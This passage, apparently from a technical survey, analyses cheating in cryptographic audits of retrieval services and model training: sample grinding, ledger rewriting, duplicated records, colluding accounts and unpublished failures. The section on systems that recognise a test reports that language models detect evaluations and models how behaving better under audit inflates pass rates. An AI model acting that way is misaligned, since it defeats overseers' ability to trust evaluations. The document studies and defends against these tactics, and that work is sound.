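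Burnat's provider could use the same rule without sampling. The verifier would use the audit's window as its name, and the provider would register one message containing all its hashes before the window opened. The provider could still prepare fifty policies, but only one could get a full set of receipts.

An earlier draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, had no such rule. A commitment was valid if any server recorded it, and the servers only reported how many commitments each key had made in the past hour and month. A dishonest server could also backdate a commitment by much more than the three seconds or so that the draft gives as the maximum. The draft relies on each receipt including the beacon value that was current on arrival, but old beacon values are public, so the server can copy last week's value into a receipt it writes today. A beacon value in a document shows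 only that the document was finished after the value appeared. In the later paper, Karamuk and colleagues accept that a verifier can't detect backdating from a single receipt, which is why they need at least one of the required servers to be honest.

### Abandoning a bad draw

The beacon value is public, so the data holder knows its sample before the verifier has seen a receipt. If the sample contains bad items, the data holder can discard its receipts, say that one of the servers didn't respond, and ask to try again under a new name. The excuse is believable because, even with the better choice of anchor, 14 of the 140 trials in the table did not get a receipt from all three servers.

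The verifier therefore asks the required servers itself. After the selecting round, each server supplies a signed list of the names it has registered for the data holder, and the commitment registered under the name of this audit. There are three possible results:

- If any server has a commitment with the data holder's signature under that name, that commitment is the audit. The data holder must produce all its receipts and the selected items, or the audit fails.
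- If the servers have two different commitments under the name, the audit fails.
- If every server answers and none has a commitment under the name, the data holder may try again under a new one.

A data holder can't hide a draw from this query. Any commitment that could still pass must have reached the honest server before the beacon value appeared, and that server will report it. A dishonest server also can't frame the data holder by inventing an entry, because the verifier ignores commitments without the data holder's signature. The verifier has to ask before the storage period ends, which the earlier draft set at one month by default.

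This protection can cause honest data holders to fail the audit. If two servers register a commitment and the third crashes, the data holder can never complete its set of receipts. Requiring more servers makes collusion harder but such failures more common. If five servers are required and each is independently unavailable 1% of the time, about 5% of honest audits would fail. Karamuk and colleagues suggest selecting with a later beacon round, which gives slow submissions more time to arrive but doesn't help if a server stays down.

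### Other names, other keys and colluding servers

The rule covers only the name that the verifier fixed, so it does not protect a verifier who accepts any name the data holder offers. A data holder can register the same items under other labels or sequence numbers and then propose whichever one favors it most for the audit. The verifier can detect this by reading the servers' lists, if they are complete.

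New keys are a bigger problem, because anyone can create them for free and the lists don't link one key to another. Someone outside the protocol has to tie each key to an identifiable organisation. Karamuk and colleagues plan to do this in a multi-institution video benchmark, where each institution joins by invitation and runs one node under one identity.

If all the required servers collude with the data holder, the guarantee fails. They can wait for the beacon value, help the data holder find a commitment that produces a favorable sample, and sign receipts with an earlier time. They can also leave inconvenient commitments off their lists. Karamuk and colleagues propose two additions that they have not yet built. A timestamp from an outside authority would prove that the commitment existed before the beacon value, so the colluding parties would need to corrupt that authority as well. A public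 log of all registrations would let outsiders notice missing entries.

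## Checking the audited run against the commitments

### One query, from arrival to verdict

Once the provider has published its commitments, the audit window opens and queries arrive. In Burnat's audit, an employee's search for "parental leave policy" sets off four steps:

1. The service searches the employer's index with noisy scores and passes the five best documents to the language model.
2. The provider generates a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed embedder, seed and index, and searched only this tenant's documents.
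3. The provider appends a record to the ledger, which is a growing Merkle tree, and publishes the new root. The record contains the account, the tenant, a timestamp, the proof, and hashes of the query and the returned documents.
4. The provider gives the account a signed receipt with the account's name, the two hashes, the record's position in the ledger and the new root.

The receipt can't be issued until the proof is finished, because the receipt includes a root that covers the record, and the record includes the proof. Burnat estimates this wait at about 9 seconds for an index of 100,000 documents. An employee who reads the answer and closes the page before then may never collect the receipt.

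The ledger is public and the query hashes have no salt. Anyone can therefore hash "parental leave policy" and see which accounts searched for it.

At the end of the window, the provider runs the collusion detector and publishes the result with a proof. The verifier then works through five checks:

1. The provider published all five commitments before the window opened.
2. The proofs in the records are valid. The verifier checks either all of them or a random sample.
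3. The ledger has only grown, and every receipt that an account submits matches the record at the stated position.
4. The detector's proof is valid, and the largest group it found is within the coalition cap.
5. The verifier computes the leakage bound from the committed policy.

If any of the first four checks fails, so does the audit.

Burnat doesn't estimate the computation needed for the detector's proof, which could be the largest part. A million queries form about 500 billion pairs. If comparing one pair takes 384 multiplications, and each multiplication is one constraint that takes the microsecond Burnat assumes, a proof covering every pair would take about six years, so a practical detector would have to compare far fewer pairs.

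### What a receipt can expose

Suppose twelve accounts collude and the cap is ten. The provider would fail the fourth check, so it wants to remove some of those accounts' records from the ledger before the detector runs.

The employee's receipt gives position 5,210. If the provider deletes an earlier record, the later ones move up and position 5,210 holds someone else's query. The hashes no longer match, and the provider can't claim that the employee made up the receipt, because the provider signed it. Altering the employee's own record, for instance to hide which documents the service returned, causes the same mismatch.

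A careful provider would replace the colluders' records instead of deleting them. It could invent harmless queries for the same accounts, answer them honestly, and put those records in the same positions with valid proofs. The employee's record stays where it was, so the receipt still matches. The verifier also checks that the final ledger extends the empty one, but this check always passes because every list extends the empty list.

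The receipt contains enough information to catch this, although Burnat's checks don't use it. Its root covers every record up to that moment. The verifier could demand a consistency proof between that root and the final one, as readers of a public log do. A provider that had replaced an earlier record couldn't supply this proof.

Burnat assumes that at least one account outside the coalition submits its receipts. If none does, the provider can rebuild the whole ledger after the window closes, and the verifier would have nothing to compare it with unless somebody had saved the roots as they were published. The colluders hold receipts for the missing records, but they have no reason to submit them.

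One honest account may not be enough either, because a root from the first morning does not cover later records. The verifier could, with the tenant's permission, open its own account and send queries until the window closes.

Even that would not reveal a query that the provider answered without recording it. The missing receipt is visible only from the account that sent the query. An honest employee's software could report it, but a colluder would not.

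### Checking every record or a sample

To save time, the verifier can check $s$ records drawn at random. If a fraction $\beta$ of all records violate the protocol, each draw finds a sound record with probability $1-\beta$, and all $s$ draws do so with probability $(1-\beta)^s$. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

$$1-(1-\beta)^s .$$

Since $1-\beta$ is at most $e^{-\beta}$, the chance of missing every violation is at most $e^{-\beta s}$. To keep it below a chosen level $\eta$, the verifier needs

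$$s\ge\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\beta}.$$

Burnat proposes a $\beta$ of 1% and an $\eta$ of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The logarithm is then 13.86, so the verifier needs 1,387 records, which Burnat rounds to 1,400. Checking them takes about 11 seconds at 8 milliseconds per proof, however long the ledger is.

The sample is much less likely to catch rarer violations. The table assumes a ledger of a million records, for example from 100 accounts with 10,000 queries each.

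| Bad records in the ledger | Chance that a sample of 1,387 includes one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.14% |

A provider may need to cheat only once, since a single answer without noise reveals the true ranking for that query. If one record in a million is bad, the verifier would have to check 950,000 records to have a 95% chance of catching it.

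A full check requires only modest computation from the verifier. At 8 milliseconds each, a million proofs take 2.2 hours to verify on one machine. Burnat acknowledges that rare violations call for a full check, but considers it too resource-intensive for busy services.

### What the theorem guarantees

Burnat's soundness theorem differs between the two modes. In the full mode, the verifier checks every record and at least one honest account submits its receipts. If the audit passes and the true coalition is no larger than the cap, the search results satisfy differential privacy for any single tenant during the window, with the reported bound and the joint delta from the policy.

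In the sampled mode, the theorem gives only the detection probability above. The leakage bound depends on the unchecked records also following the protocol, which checking a sample cannot establish. The detection probability also covers only records in the ledger, so receipts matter in this mode too, although they appear in the theorem only for the full mode.

The theorem assumes a sound and zero-knowledge proof system, a collision-resistant hash function, a binding index commitment, and a noise sampler that is statistically close to a true Gaussian. It covers the choice of documents but not the text the language model writes from them. Attackers from other tenants are in scope only if faulty access controls let them search the index.

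The verifier can't confirm the condition on the true coalition. The detector provides some evidence about it, but the theorem doesn't use the detector's estimate. If eleven accounts collude unnoticed under a cap of ten, the audit can still pass, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Drawing the sample after the ledger closes

The detection formula also assumes that the provider cannot predict or influence the draw. If the verifier announced the positions in advance, the provider could process those queries correctly and cheat on the rest.

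Computing the sample from the final ledger root alone is not much safer, because it allows grinding, as in the *OVIG* example. If the proofs use Groth16, one of the systems that Burnat suggests, the provider can get a new root in about a millisecond by turning the last record's proof into a different valid proof of the same statement. If 1% of the records are bad and a sample has a one-in-a-million chance of missing them all, the provider would need about a million attempts to get such a sample, or perhaps half an hour of computation.

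*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measures this kind of attack on a protocol for language models. The provider divides a model's computation into chunks, commits to the values passed between them, and proves that a random sample of chunks is correct. In a test with the small model GPT-2, the attacker falsified two of 25 chunks, and the protocol sampled ten. A single random sample would include at least one false chunk 65% of the time. When the sample depended only on the provider's commitments, the attacker could change a commitment and get a new sample in 12.5 milliseconds. It escaped detection after three attempts on average and never needed more than 16 in 200 trials.

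Lim and Yong then fixed the commitments and varied the challenge 2,000 times. The falsified chunks escaped detection in 33.9% of the draws, close to the expected 35%. The provider gets only one such chance if the challenge comes from outside after the commitments are made and the provider cannot submit a second set.

### Who generates the proofs, and when

In Burnat's design, sampling saves the verifier's time but not the provider's, because every record contains a proof. With a million records, the verifier checks 0.14% of the proofs. Generating all of them at 8.8 seconds each takes the provider 102 days of computation, which would keep four machines busy for most of a 30-day window.

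The provider could instead leave the proofs out of the ledger and generate them after the draw. The commitments, hashes and timestamp already determine what it must prove about each record, so waiting gives it no new way to cheat. It would have to keep the queries until the audit ended, but it could prove 1,387 records in 3.4 hours and issue every receipt immediately.

Lim and Yong's protocol commits to every chunk of a run, then proves a selection of them. With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, and proving all 47 took 1,256. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, committing to all 163 chunks and proving five took 21 minutes. Two of the five were always the first and last chunks, so a single false chunk elsewhere had only a 3 in 161 chance of being selected, or 1.9%. If every run contained one such false chunk, catching the fault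 with 95% confidence would take 160 independent audits. Lim and Yong both work for TrueOpen, which intends to deploy the protocol.

Qiu and colleagues likewise generate proofs of vector searches only on request, but they do not try to prevent a provider from refusing. An audit that postpones its proofs therefore needs a deadline for producing them, and it must count a refusal as a failure, as Karamuk and colleagues' protocol does.

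### ZkAudit and its alternatives

ZkAudit, an earlier protocol described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, brought proof-based audits to modern neural networks in 2024. The provider publishes commitments to its training data and final weights, with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. A user can later ask any question about the data or model that a program can answer. The provider runs the program on the committed material and returns the answer with a second proof. In Burnat's audit, by contrast, everyone knows the question from the start.

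The researchers tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and a small film recommender, and estimated what the proofs would cost on rented cloud computers:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Estimating an item's rank among recommendations to within 5 percentage points, to detect censorship | $0.42 |
| The same to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Comparing about 1,000 training images with a copyrighted one | $108 |
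| Training the recommender twice to see how a change affects it | $8,456 |

The two lowest cost figures leave out the proof of training. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and can't detect whether someone manipulated the training data before the provider committed to it.

The same paper discusses three alternatives. The provider could publish the data, seed and weights so that anyone could repeat the training, but that would reveal its secrets. The parties could compute the answer jointly under encryption, but for a small image model this might mean transferring 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of about $450,000. The provider could also open everything to a trusted auditor, but the researchers consider this rarely practical because the auditor needs specialised expertise, strong security and the trust of both sides.

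### Sealed records and selective replay

When the two sides do agree on an auditor, replaying part of the run can replace the proofs. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this kind of audit to fine-tuning, in which a provider trains a language model further on a client's data. The provider saves the complete training state every few steps. It also records a salted hash of each step, which covers the loss (the model's error) and the size of the change to the weights. After the last step, it commits to the records with a Merkle root.

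The auditor draws steps to check only after that. For each step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training up to that step, and compares the results bit for bit.

The auditor checks unusual steps more often. It ranks all steps by their reported losses and weight changes, takes 80% of the sample from the top 15%, and draws the rest from all the steps not yet chosen. The provider reports these figures and could falsify them, so the auditor uses them only to choose which steps to check, and determines whether each one passes by replaying it.

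In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues planted three faults in 100 training steps: a false loss, a false weight change and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps, confirmed seven, and stopped at the eighth, which contained the false weight change. The provider had reported a change of zero, and the replay gave 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, and the training took 363. The draw had missed the false loss, and the auditor stopped before reaching the skipped update. Separate checks of those two steps caught both faults.

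Xia and colleagues also calculated how many steps the auditor must sample to have a 90% chance of selecting a faulty one, and timed audits of that size on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Faults in 100 steps | Steps needed, uniform draw | Steps needed, guided draw | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
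| Update skipped in 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates ranked among the most unusual steps, so most of the guided draws fell on steps without a skipped update. A provider who knows the ranking rule could also smooth its reported figures to stay out of the top 15%. Calculating the sample sizes in the table requires knowing how many faults there are and where they rank, which a real auditor would not know.

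The deterministic software and record-keeping needed for exact replay also slow the provider down, adding 13–50% to the training time of the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the texts. The prototype drew its sample with a local random number generator after sealing, so outsiders have to trust the auditor that the steps happened in that order. A public beacon would let them check the order themselves.

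Replay would be simpler for a RAG audit than for a training run, because each answer depends only on the committed parts and its own record, while a training step depends on all the steps before it. The auditor would need no saved states, and repeating a search of 100,000 documents should take a fraction of a second. The auditor would still compare the opened files with the commitments and the results with the ledger.

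But the auditor would hold the seed and could use it to remove the noise from every answer. That does little harm if the auditor is allowed to read the documents anyway, as a tenant's own auditor might be. The provider could not give the same access to a competitor or the public.

The comparison below uses Burnat's modelled figures for a million queries on an index of 100,000 documents. The proving times exclude the embedder and the detector.

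| Arrangement | Provider's extra work | Verifier's work | Secrets opened to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove and check every record | 102 days | 2.2 hours | None intended |
| Prove every record, check 1,387 | 102 days | 11 seconds | None intended |
| Draw 1,387 records, then prove them | 3.4 hours | 11 seconds | None intended |
| Auditor repeats the searches | Keeping the queries | About as long as the searches took | Index, embedder and seed |

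### When nobody compares the plan with the result

All these arrangements depend on somebody comparing the audited run with the commitments. Clinical trials show what can happen when nobody is responsible for making such a comparison. Researchers are supposed to register a trial's primary outcome, its main measure of success, before the trial starts, and anyone can later compare the public entry with the published paper.

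In clinical trials, published outcomes often differ from registered ones. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites a 2009 study that found discrepancies in 46 of 147 properly registered trials (31.3%) and a 2017 study that found them in 39 of 216 cancer trials (18%). Across 27 studies in an earlier systematic review, the median rate was 31%.

*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals, of which 76 (26.7%) had a major discrepancy. In 32 of those 76, the researchers measured the outcome at a different time from the one registered. In 21, the published paper left out a registered primary outcome, and in 13 it promoted a secondary outcome to primary. Six papers demoted a primary outcome to secondary, and four introduced a new primary outcome.

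Such changes can be innocent, for example when an epidemic delays the measurements, but the paper should explain them. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 publications (26.6%) did not match the registration at all, and another 98 matched only in part. Only four publications gave specific reasons.

Early registration is uncommon in some fields. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement, and only 13 of them had registered in advance. Four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched the one they had registered and left unchanged.

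In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made the comparison themselves for every new trial in five leading journals that had endorsed guidelines on correct reporting. They found 58 misreported trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each.

Deciding whether two descriptions mean the same outcome takes time and judgement, and the gastroenterology study needed three reviewers to do it. Comparing hashes needs no judgement, so a customer's software could do it automatically and reject any verdict that arrives without the original commitments, the final ledger root and the list of records checked.

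## Cheating that commitments do not stop

A provider can pass every hash comparison and still cheat. Extra rules deal with some of this cheating. A random number from the customer prevents seed grinding, a fixed name for each audit prevents repeated commitments, and a full check catches bad records that a sample would miss. But a provider can still tamper with a component before committing to it, or cheat in a part of the service that no commitment covers.

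### Tampering before the commitment

A hash commits a provider to its embedder even if the provider tampered with it beforehand. Suppose a provider wants to keep complaints about a certain manager out of the search results. Before the window opens, it retrains the embedder so that any text containing the manager's name gets a vector far from those of ordinary queries. It then commits to this model, uses it for every query, and proves claim A1 truthfully.

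The leakage bound still holds in this case because it applies to any embedder whose vectors have length 1, but the search results are wrong. Burnat also warns that committing to an embedder doesn't make it resistant to inversion, an attack that reconstructs a text from its vector.

The best defence is to use a public embedder. The verifier can hash the published weights together with the prompt template, tokenizer and schema, all of which Burnat treats as publishable, and compare the result with $C_{\mathrm{emb}}$. A match shows that the provider didn't alter the model, though the original developer might have. If the provider uses its own embedder, the verifier can only test it on queries drawn after the commitment. If the manager's name appears in one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including it.

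The index has the same weakness. Just before computing the root, the provider can remove the complaint or add a hundred harmless documents that outrank it. The proof of claim A3 then correctly shows that the complaint was not among the best results. Karamuk and colleagues note that their own protocol has the same limit, because a random sample shows the quality of the committed items but not whether the data holder committed all of them. They add that auditing standards contain an explicit warning about this, and that election audits leave the check for completeness to a separate compliance audit.

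In a RAG service, the tenant can check for missing documents because it knows what it uploaded. The provider could issue a signed receipt for each upload, as it does for each query. The tenant could then ask for a Merkle opening of any document, and could detect planted documents by comparing its own total with the number under the root. This only works if the tenant wants to know, and its management may be glad that the complaint is missing.

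### Copied records

Copying a record harms privacy more than removing one. Luck and colleagues describe how a provider can use copies to defeat Confidential-DPproof, a scheme for certifying that a model was trained with differential privacy. The provider commits to its training data and proves in zero knowledge that it used DP-SGD, the standard private training method. At every step, DP-SGD limits each record's influence on the model and adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. The certified $\varepsilon$ therefore limits what the model reveals about one record, and this limit applies to a person only if each person has one record.

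The provider can cheat by putting $n$ copies of someone's record into the training data, committing to the data, and then training honestly. The proof of training is still valid and the noise is still the right size for one record, but the person now has up to $n$ times the permitted influence. By the standard rule for groups of records, a certified $\varepsilon$ of 1 guarantees only an $\varepsilon$ of 10 for someone whose record appears ten times, which raises the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from 2.7 to about 22,000.

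Duplicates also weaken the bound in Burnat's audit, and there they can arise without any dishonesty. Suppose the index contains the complaint five times because colleagues forwarded it. Removing the complaint then changes five scores instead of one. The service adds separate noise to each, so anyone who sees the noisy scores gets five readings from every query. This helps attackers as much as having five times as many accounts. With $k$ accounts and $m$ copies, the leading term of the leakage becomes

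$$\sqrt{k\,m}\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{acc}} .$$

For ten accounts and five copies of each, this is 7.07, the same as for fifty accounts with no duplicates, but the audit still reports 3.16. The damage grows only with the square root of the number of copies because each copy has its own noise. In DP-SGD, all the copies are added into one sum that gets noise only once, so the damage can grow in direct proportion to the number of copies.

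This result follows from Burnat's formula, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The trial on a million web passages could not have shown it, because Burnat chose test passages that had no close match elsewhere in the collection.

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record in the training data with a personal key, and that the provider prove every record has a different person's signature. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop more general forgeries. Someone would also have to link the keys to real people, or the provider could invent people to sign the copies.

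Signatures work less well for an index, because several people may have good reason to file the same text. The provider could instead declare a maximum number of copies, multiply the noise by the square root of that number, and prove that no vector appears more often. But this proof would miss near-copies, such as a forwarded complaint with a new greeting, because their vectors differ slightly. To catch them, the proof would have to compare every pair of documents for similarity, and 100,000 documents form about five billion pairs.

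### Workloads that the provider can guess

Committing first gives little protection if the provider can work out the test in advance. According to Luck and colleagues, a company that audits another's model usually discloses its test data, which may be a public benchmark or its own synthetic cases.

An auditor who writes new questions every time can still be predictable. If all the questions follow fifty templates, such as "How many days of leave do I get for...?", the provider can tune its system to the templates without seeing the questions. Drawing the questions after the commitment doesn't prevent this, because the sampling theorem only guarantees performance on questions of the same kind as those drawn.

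Test cases taken from real customers' queries are harder to prepare for and closer to what the audit is supposed to measure. Using them requires the customers' permission and someone to work out the correct answers. The results also become outdated if customers start asking different questions.

### Weak settings declared openly

Some audits let the provider declare what mix of queries its system will face. deVadoss (2026) analyses how a provider can exploit this in *Conformance as a Distribution*. Suppose a system fails on 1% of routine queries and 12% of difficult ones, and real traffic contains equal numbers of each. The true failure rate is 6.5%, which is above a limit of 5%. If the provider declares that 80% of queries are routine, the auditor tests the system on that mix and should find a failure rate of about 3.2%, which is below the limit.

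deVadoss proposes comparing the declaration with real traffic afterwards and charging a penalty based on the squared errors. In this example, both shares are wrong by 0.3, so the provider pays an extra $0.3^2+0.3^2=0.18$ times a weight that the regulator sets. In a simulation of 500 services, inadequate systems passed 46% of the time when there was no penalty. With a weight of ten times the value of a pass, they passed 0.2% of the time, the same as with honest declarations.

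Small exaggerations remain profitable at any penalty weight, because halving the exaggeration halves the gain but quarters the penalty. The regulator also has to see the real traffic, for example in a cloud company's logs.

In Burnat's audit, the provider can choose a coalition cap that suits it. A cap of 1 gives no guarantee against collusion, so the reported bound falls to about the per-account figure. Under the protocol's own rules this cap should often fail, because the detector only has to find two accounts with similar queries, although Burnat writes that it "trivially passes". A provider could avoid failing by setting the detector's time span, which the policy commitment leaves open, to a few seconds.

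A provider that only wants to pass is safer choosing a very high cap. With a cap of 1,000 and a per-account $\varepsilon$ of 1, the detector would almost never fail the audit. The bound, including the residual, would be about 104, which gives no practical protection, but a customer who read only the word "pass" would not know that.

Burnat suggests that regulators or industry bodies set a minimum cap. One number is unlikely to suit every tenant, since ten accounts may cover one firm's whole staff but only a tiny fraction of another's. A minimum set as a share of the tenant's accounts might work better. Every report of the verdict should also state the cap and the bound.

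### Systems that recognise a test

A commitment to a system includes any tendency the system has to behave better when someone is testing it. A provider can write a rule that makes the system handle new accounts from the auditor's network more carefully. A language model can also learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

Language models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models whether each came from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act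 on it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models all represent test prompts and real prompts differently internally. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

Evidence that models change their behaviour is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Developers can look for warning signs by comparing how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in ordinary traffic, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. The report cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

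If a system does act on what it recognises, the effect on a verdict can be large. In deVadoss's model, a system has a true failure rate $p$, recognises a fraction $d$ of the audit items, and avoids a fraction $g$ of its usual failures on those. The audit then shows a failure rate of

$$p\,(1-d\,g).$$

A system that normally fails 10% of the time can show a failure rate of 2.8% in an audit if it recognises 80% of the audit items and avoids 90% of its failures on them. Out of 1,000 items, it recognises 800 and fails on 8 of them instead of 80. It also fails on 20 of the 200 it doesn't recognise, so the audit finds 28 failures.

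deVadoss's example audit tests 400 items against a limit of 5% and allows up to 11 failures. This system would pass 55.5% of the time. If it could not recognise the audit, its chance of passing would be less than one in a million. deVadoss calculated how often other inadequate systems would pass if they avoided 60% of failures on recognised items:

| True failure rate | No items recognised | Half recognised | All recognised | Sealed audit |
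|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% | 0.2% |
| 8% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |

### The sealed audit

The last column refers to deVadoss's remedy, which replaces special test queries with a secret selection of real ones. Here the auditor is the committer:

1. Before the first query arrives, the auditor randomly chooses positions in the coming traffic, for example 400 of the next 100,000 queries, and publishes a salted commitment to the list.
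2. The system answers all the queries as usual.
3. An independent reviewer judges the answers at the chosen positions.
4. The auditor opens the commitment, so that anyone can check which positions it had chosen.

The accompanying proposition assumes that the system acts only on public information and what it has observed so far. Because the commitment is hiding, such a system cannot distinguish sampled queries from others. Sampled queries therefore fail at the same rate as the rest, and the measured failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the true one. A system whose true rate is at or above the limit passes with probability at most 2.5%, the error level deVadoss chose. Because the commitment is binding, the auditor cannot swap the sample after seeing the answers.

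The same sample can be used to grade evaluators who certified the system earlier. Under deVadoss's scoring rule, an evaluator gets the best expected score by stating the true failure rate, which is 10% in the worked example. If the scores came from recognisable test traffic, the evaluator would do best by stating 2.8%.

The sealed audit takes more work than a prepared test because real queries have no answer key. The reviewer also has to read customers' queries and, in a RAG service, some of the private documents. The system must not be able to observe the review while it is still answering queries. deVadoss offers no remedy if the provider controls the reviewer or if the system itself changes what customers ask. All of deVadoss's figures come from calculations and simulations, not from tests of real systems.

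An auditor could also leak the list to the provider. A randomness beacon could prevent this by selecting the sample only after the provider has committed to a record of every answer, as Burnat's ledger would allow.

Even a sealed audit can miss failures that affect a small group. Suppose searches about complaints make up 1% of traffic and fail 15% of the time, while all other searches fail 2% of the time. An audit of 400 queries would pass this system 85% of the time. deVadoss estimates that the auditor would need 31,200 queries in total to apply the 5% limit to the complaint searches separately.

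### Colluders who vary their queries

Colluders can escape Burnat's detector by keeping the similarity of their queries just below its threshold of 0.80. Burnat acknowledges this and claims reliable detection only for the three patterns used in the calibration.

Colluders can vary their queries without weakening the attack much. The attack works best when the query has the same vector as the target document, but each colluder can mix in a direction of its own, at right angles to the target and to every other colluder's direction. If every query has a similarity of $c$ to the target, any two colluders' queries have a similarity of $c^2$ to each other. A similarity of 0.79 between queries requires a $c$ of 0.89, so each query loses only 11% of its signal.

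Twenty such accounts would together get a signal about 4.0 times as strong as one account sending the ideal query. A cap of ten allows for only 3.2 times. The detector would find no group, so the audit would pass. This calculation assumes that the colluders can produce any vector, but real attackers have to find sentences with suitable vectors.

Burnat tested a cruder kind of variation, in which ten of twenty accounts sent unrelated queries. The attack's success rate fell from 0.638 to 0.593, still well above the 0.531 with a single account.

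Lowering the similarity threshold would catch more colluders but also set off many more false alarms. Setting the cap to the number of accounts that can search the index would be more reliable, because the bound would then cover every possible coalition. For a tenant with 1,000 accounts, this cap would need ten times as much noise as a cap of ten to keep the same bound, and the noise in Burnat's main experiment already drowns out the true scores. The provider would also have to stop attackers from opening new accounts during the window.

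### The answer that the customer reads

Burnat's guarantee stops at the selection of documents, and Burnat says that the language model's use of them needs a separate audit.

This is a serious gap because, although differential privacy hides whether position 417 in the index holds the complaint or another document, the language model receives the text at that position once the service selects it. The noise in Burnat's main experiment makes the results almost random, so an attacker who sends 10,000 queries from a single account to an index of 1,000 documents will bring up the complaint about 50 times. If the language model quotes it in even one answer, the attacker knows that it is in the index.

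None of the five commitments covers the language model or its instructions. A provider could search honestly and then instruct the model never to mention complaints. The customer's receipt would not expose this, because it contains a hash of the returned documents but not of the answer.

The provider could also commit to the language model and its instructions, and put a hash of the answer in the receipt. Spot checks like those in IMMACULATE could then show whether the committed model wrote the answer, but not whether the answer protects the documents. To protect them, the service would also have to limit how much any one document can influence the wording, which tends to make answers less useful.

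### Audits that nobody publishes

A provider can also run an honest audit and withhold the result. A service with a 50% chance of failing each monthly audit has a 99.98% chance of passing at least one in a year, and customers may see only that one.

*GardenBench* (2026) says that model providers often publish only some of their own evaluations. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit". He said the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

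Published results often lack the details needed to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic information needed to reproduce a result, and the developers supplied none. These figures don't measure how many unfavourable results went unpublished.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found large differences in how developers report tests of chemical and biological risks. It recommends that developers publicly register, in advance, examples of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected.

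A legal duty to publish does little if nobody enforces it. New York City employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the city's law the first in the world to require such audits and their publication.

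In December 2025, the state comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the responsible agency had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers didn't post their audits.

If a provider has to enter its commitments in a public log with a due date for the verdict, readers can see which audits have no verdict by then and count them as failures. But the provider can still rehearse the whole audit in private and log its commitments only when it expects to pass. Banning rehearsals would be a mistake, because honest providers use them to find faults. A regulator could instead set the audit dates, though a provider could still improve its service just for those dates.

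The table lists the remaining cheats by stage.

| Cheat | Stage | Best countermeasure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered embedder | Before commitment | Public model with a known hash | Faults in the public model; private models |
| Documents left out or planted | Before commitment | Upload receipts and a document count | Tenants who don't check |
| Copied records | Before commitment | Personal signatures, or noise for a declared number of copies | Invented people; reworded copies |
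| Guessable workload | Before commitment | Fresh cases from real traffic | Effort; later changes in traffic |
| Easy query mix | Before commitment | Penalty based on real traffic | Small exaggerations |
| Weak coalition cap | Before commitment | Required minimum | No agreed number |
| Recognised audit traffic | During the audit | Sealed audit | Biased reviewers; leaked lists |
| Colluders with varied queries | During the audit | Cap that covers every account | Much more noise |
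| Leaks or omissions in the answer | Outside the audited part | Commitment to the language model; private generation | Less useful answers |
| Unpublished failures | After the audit | Public log with due dates | Private rehearsals |
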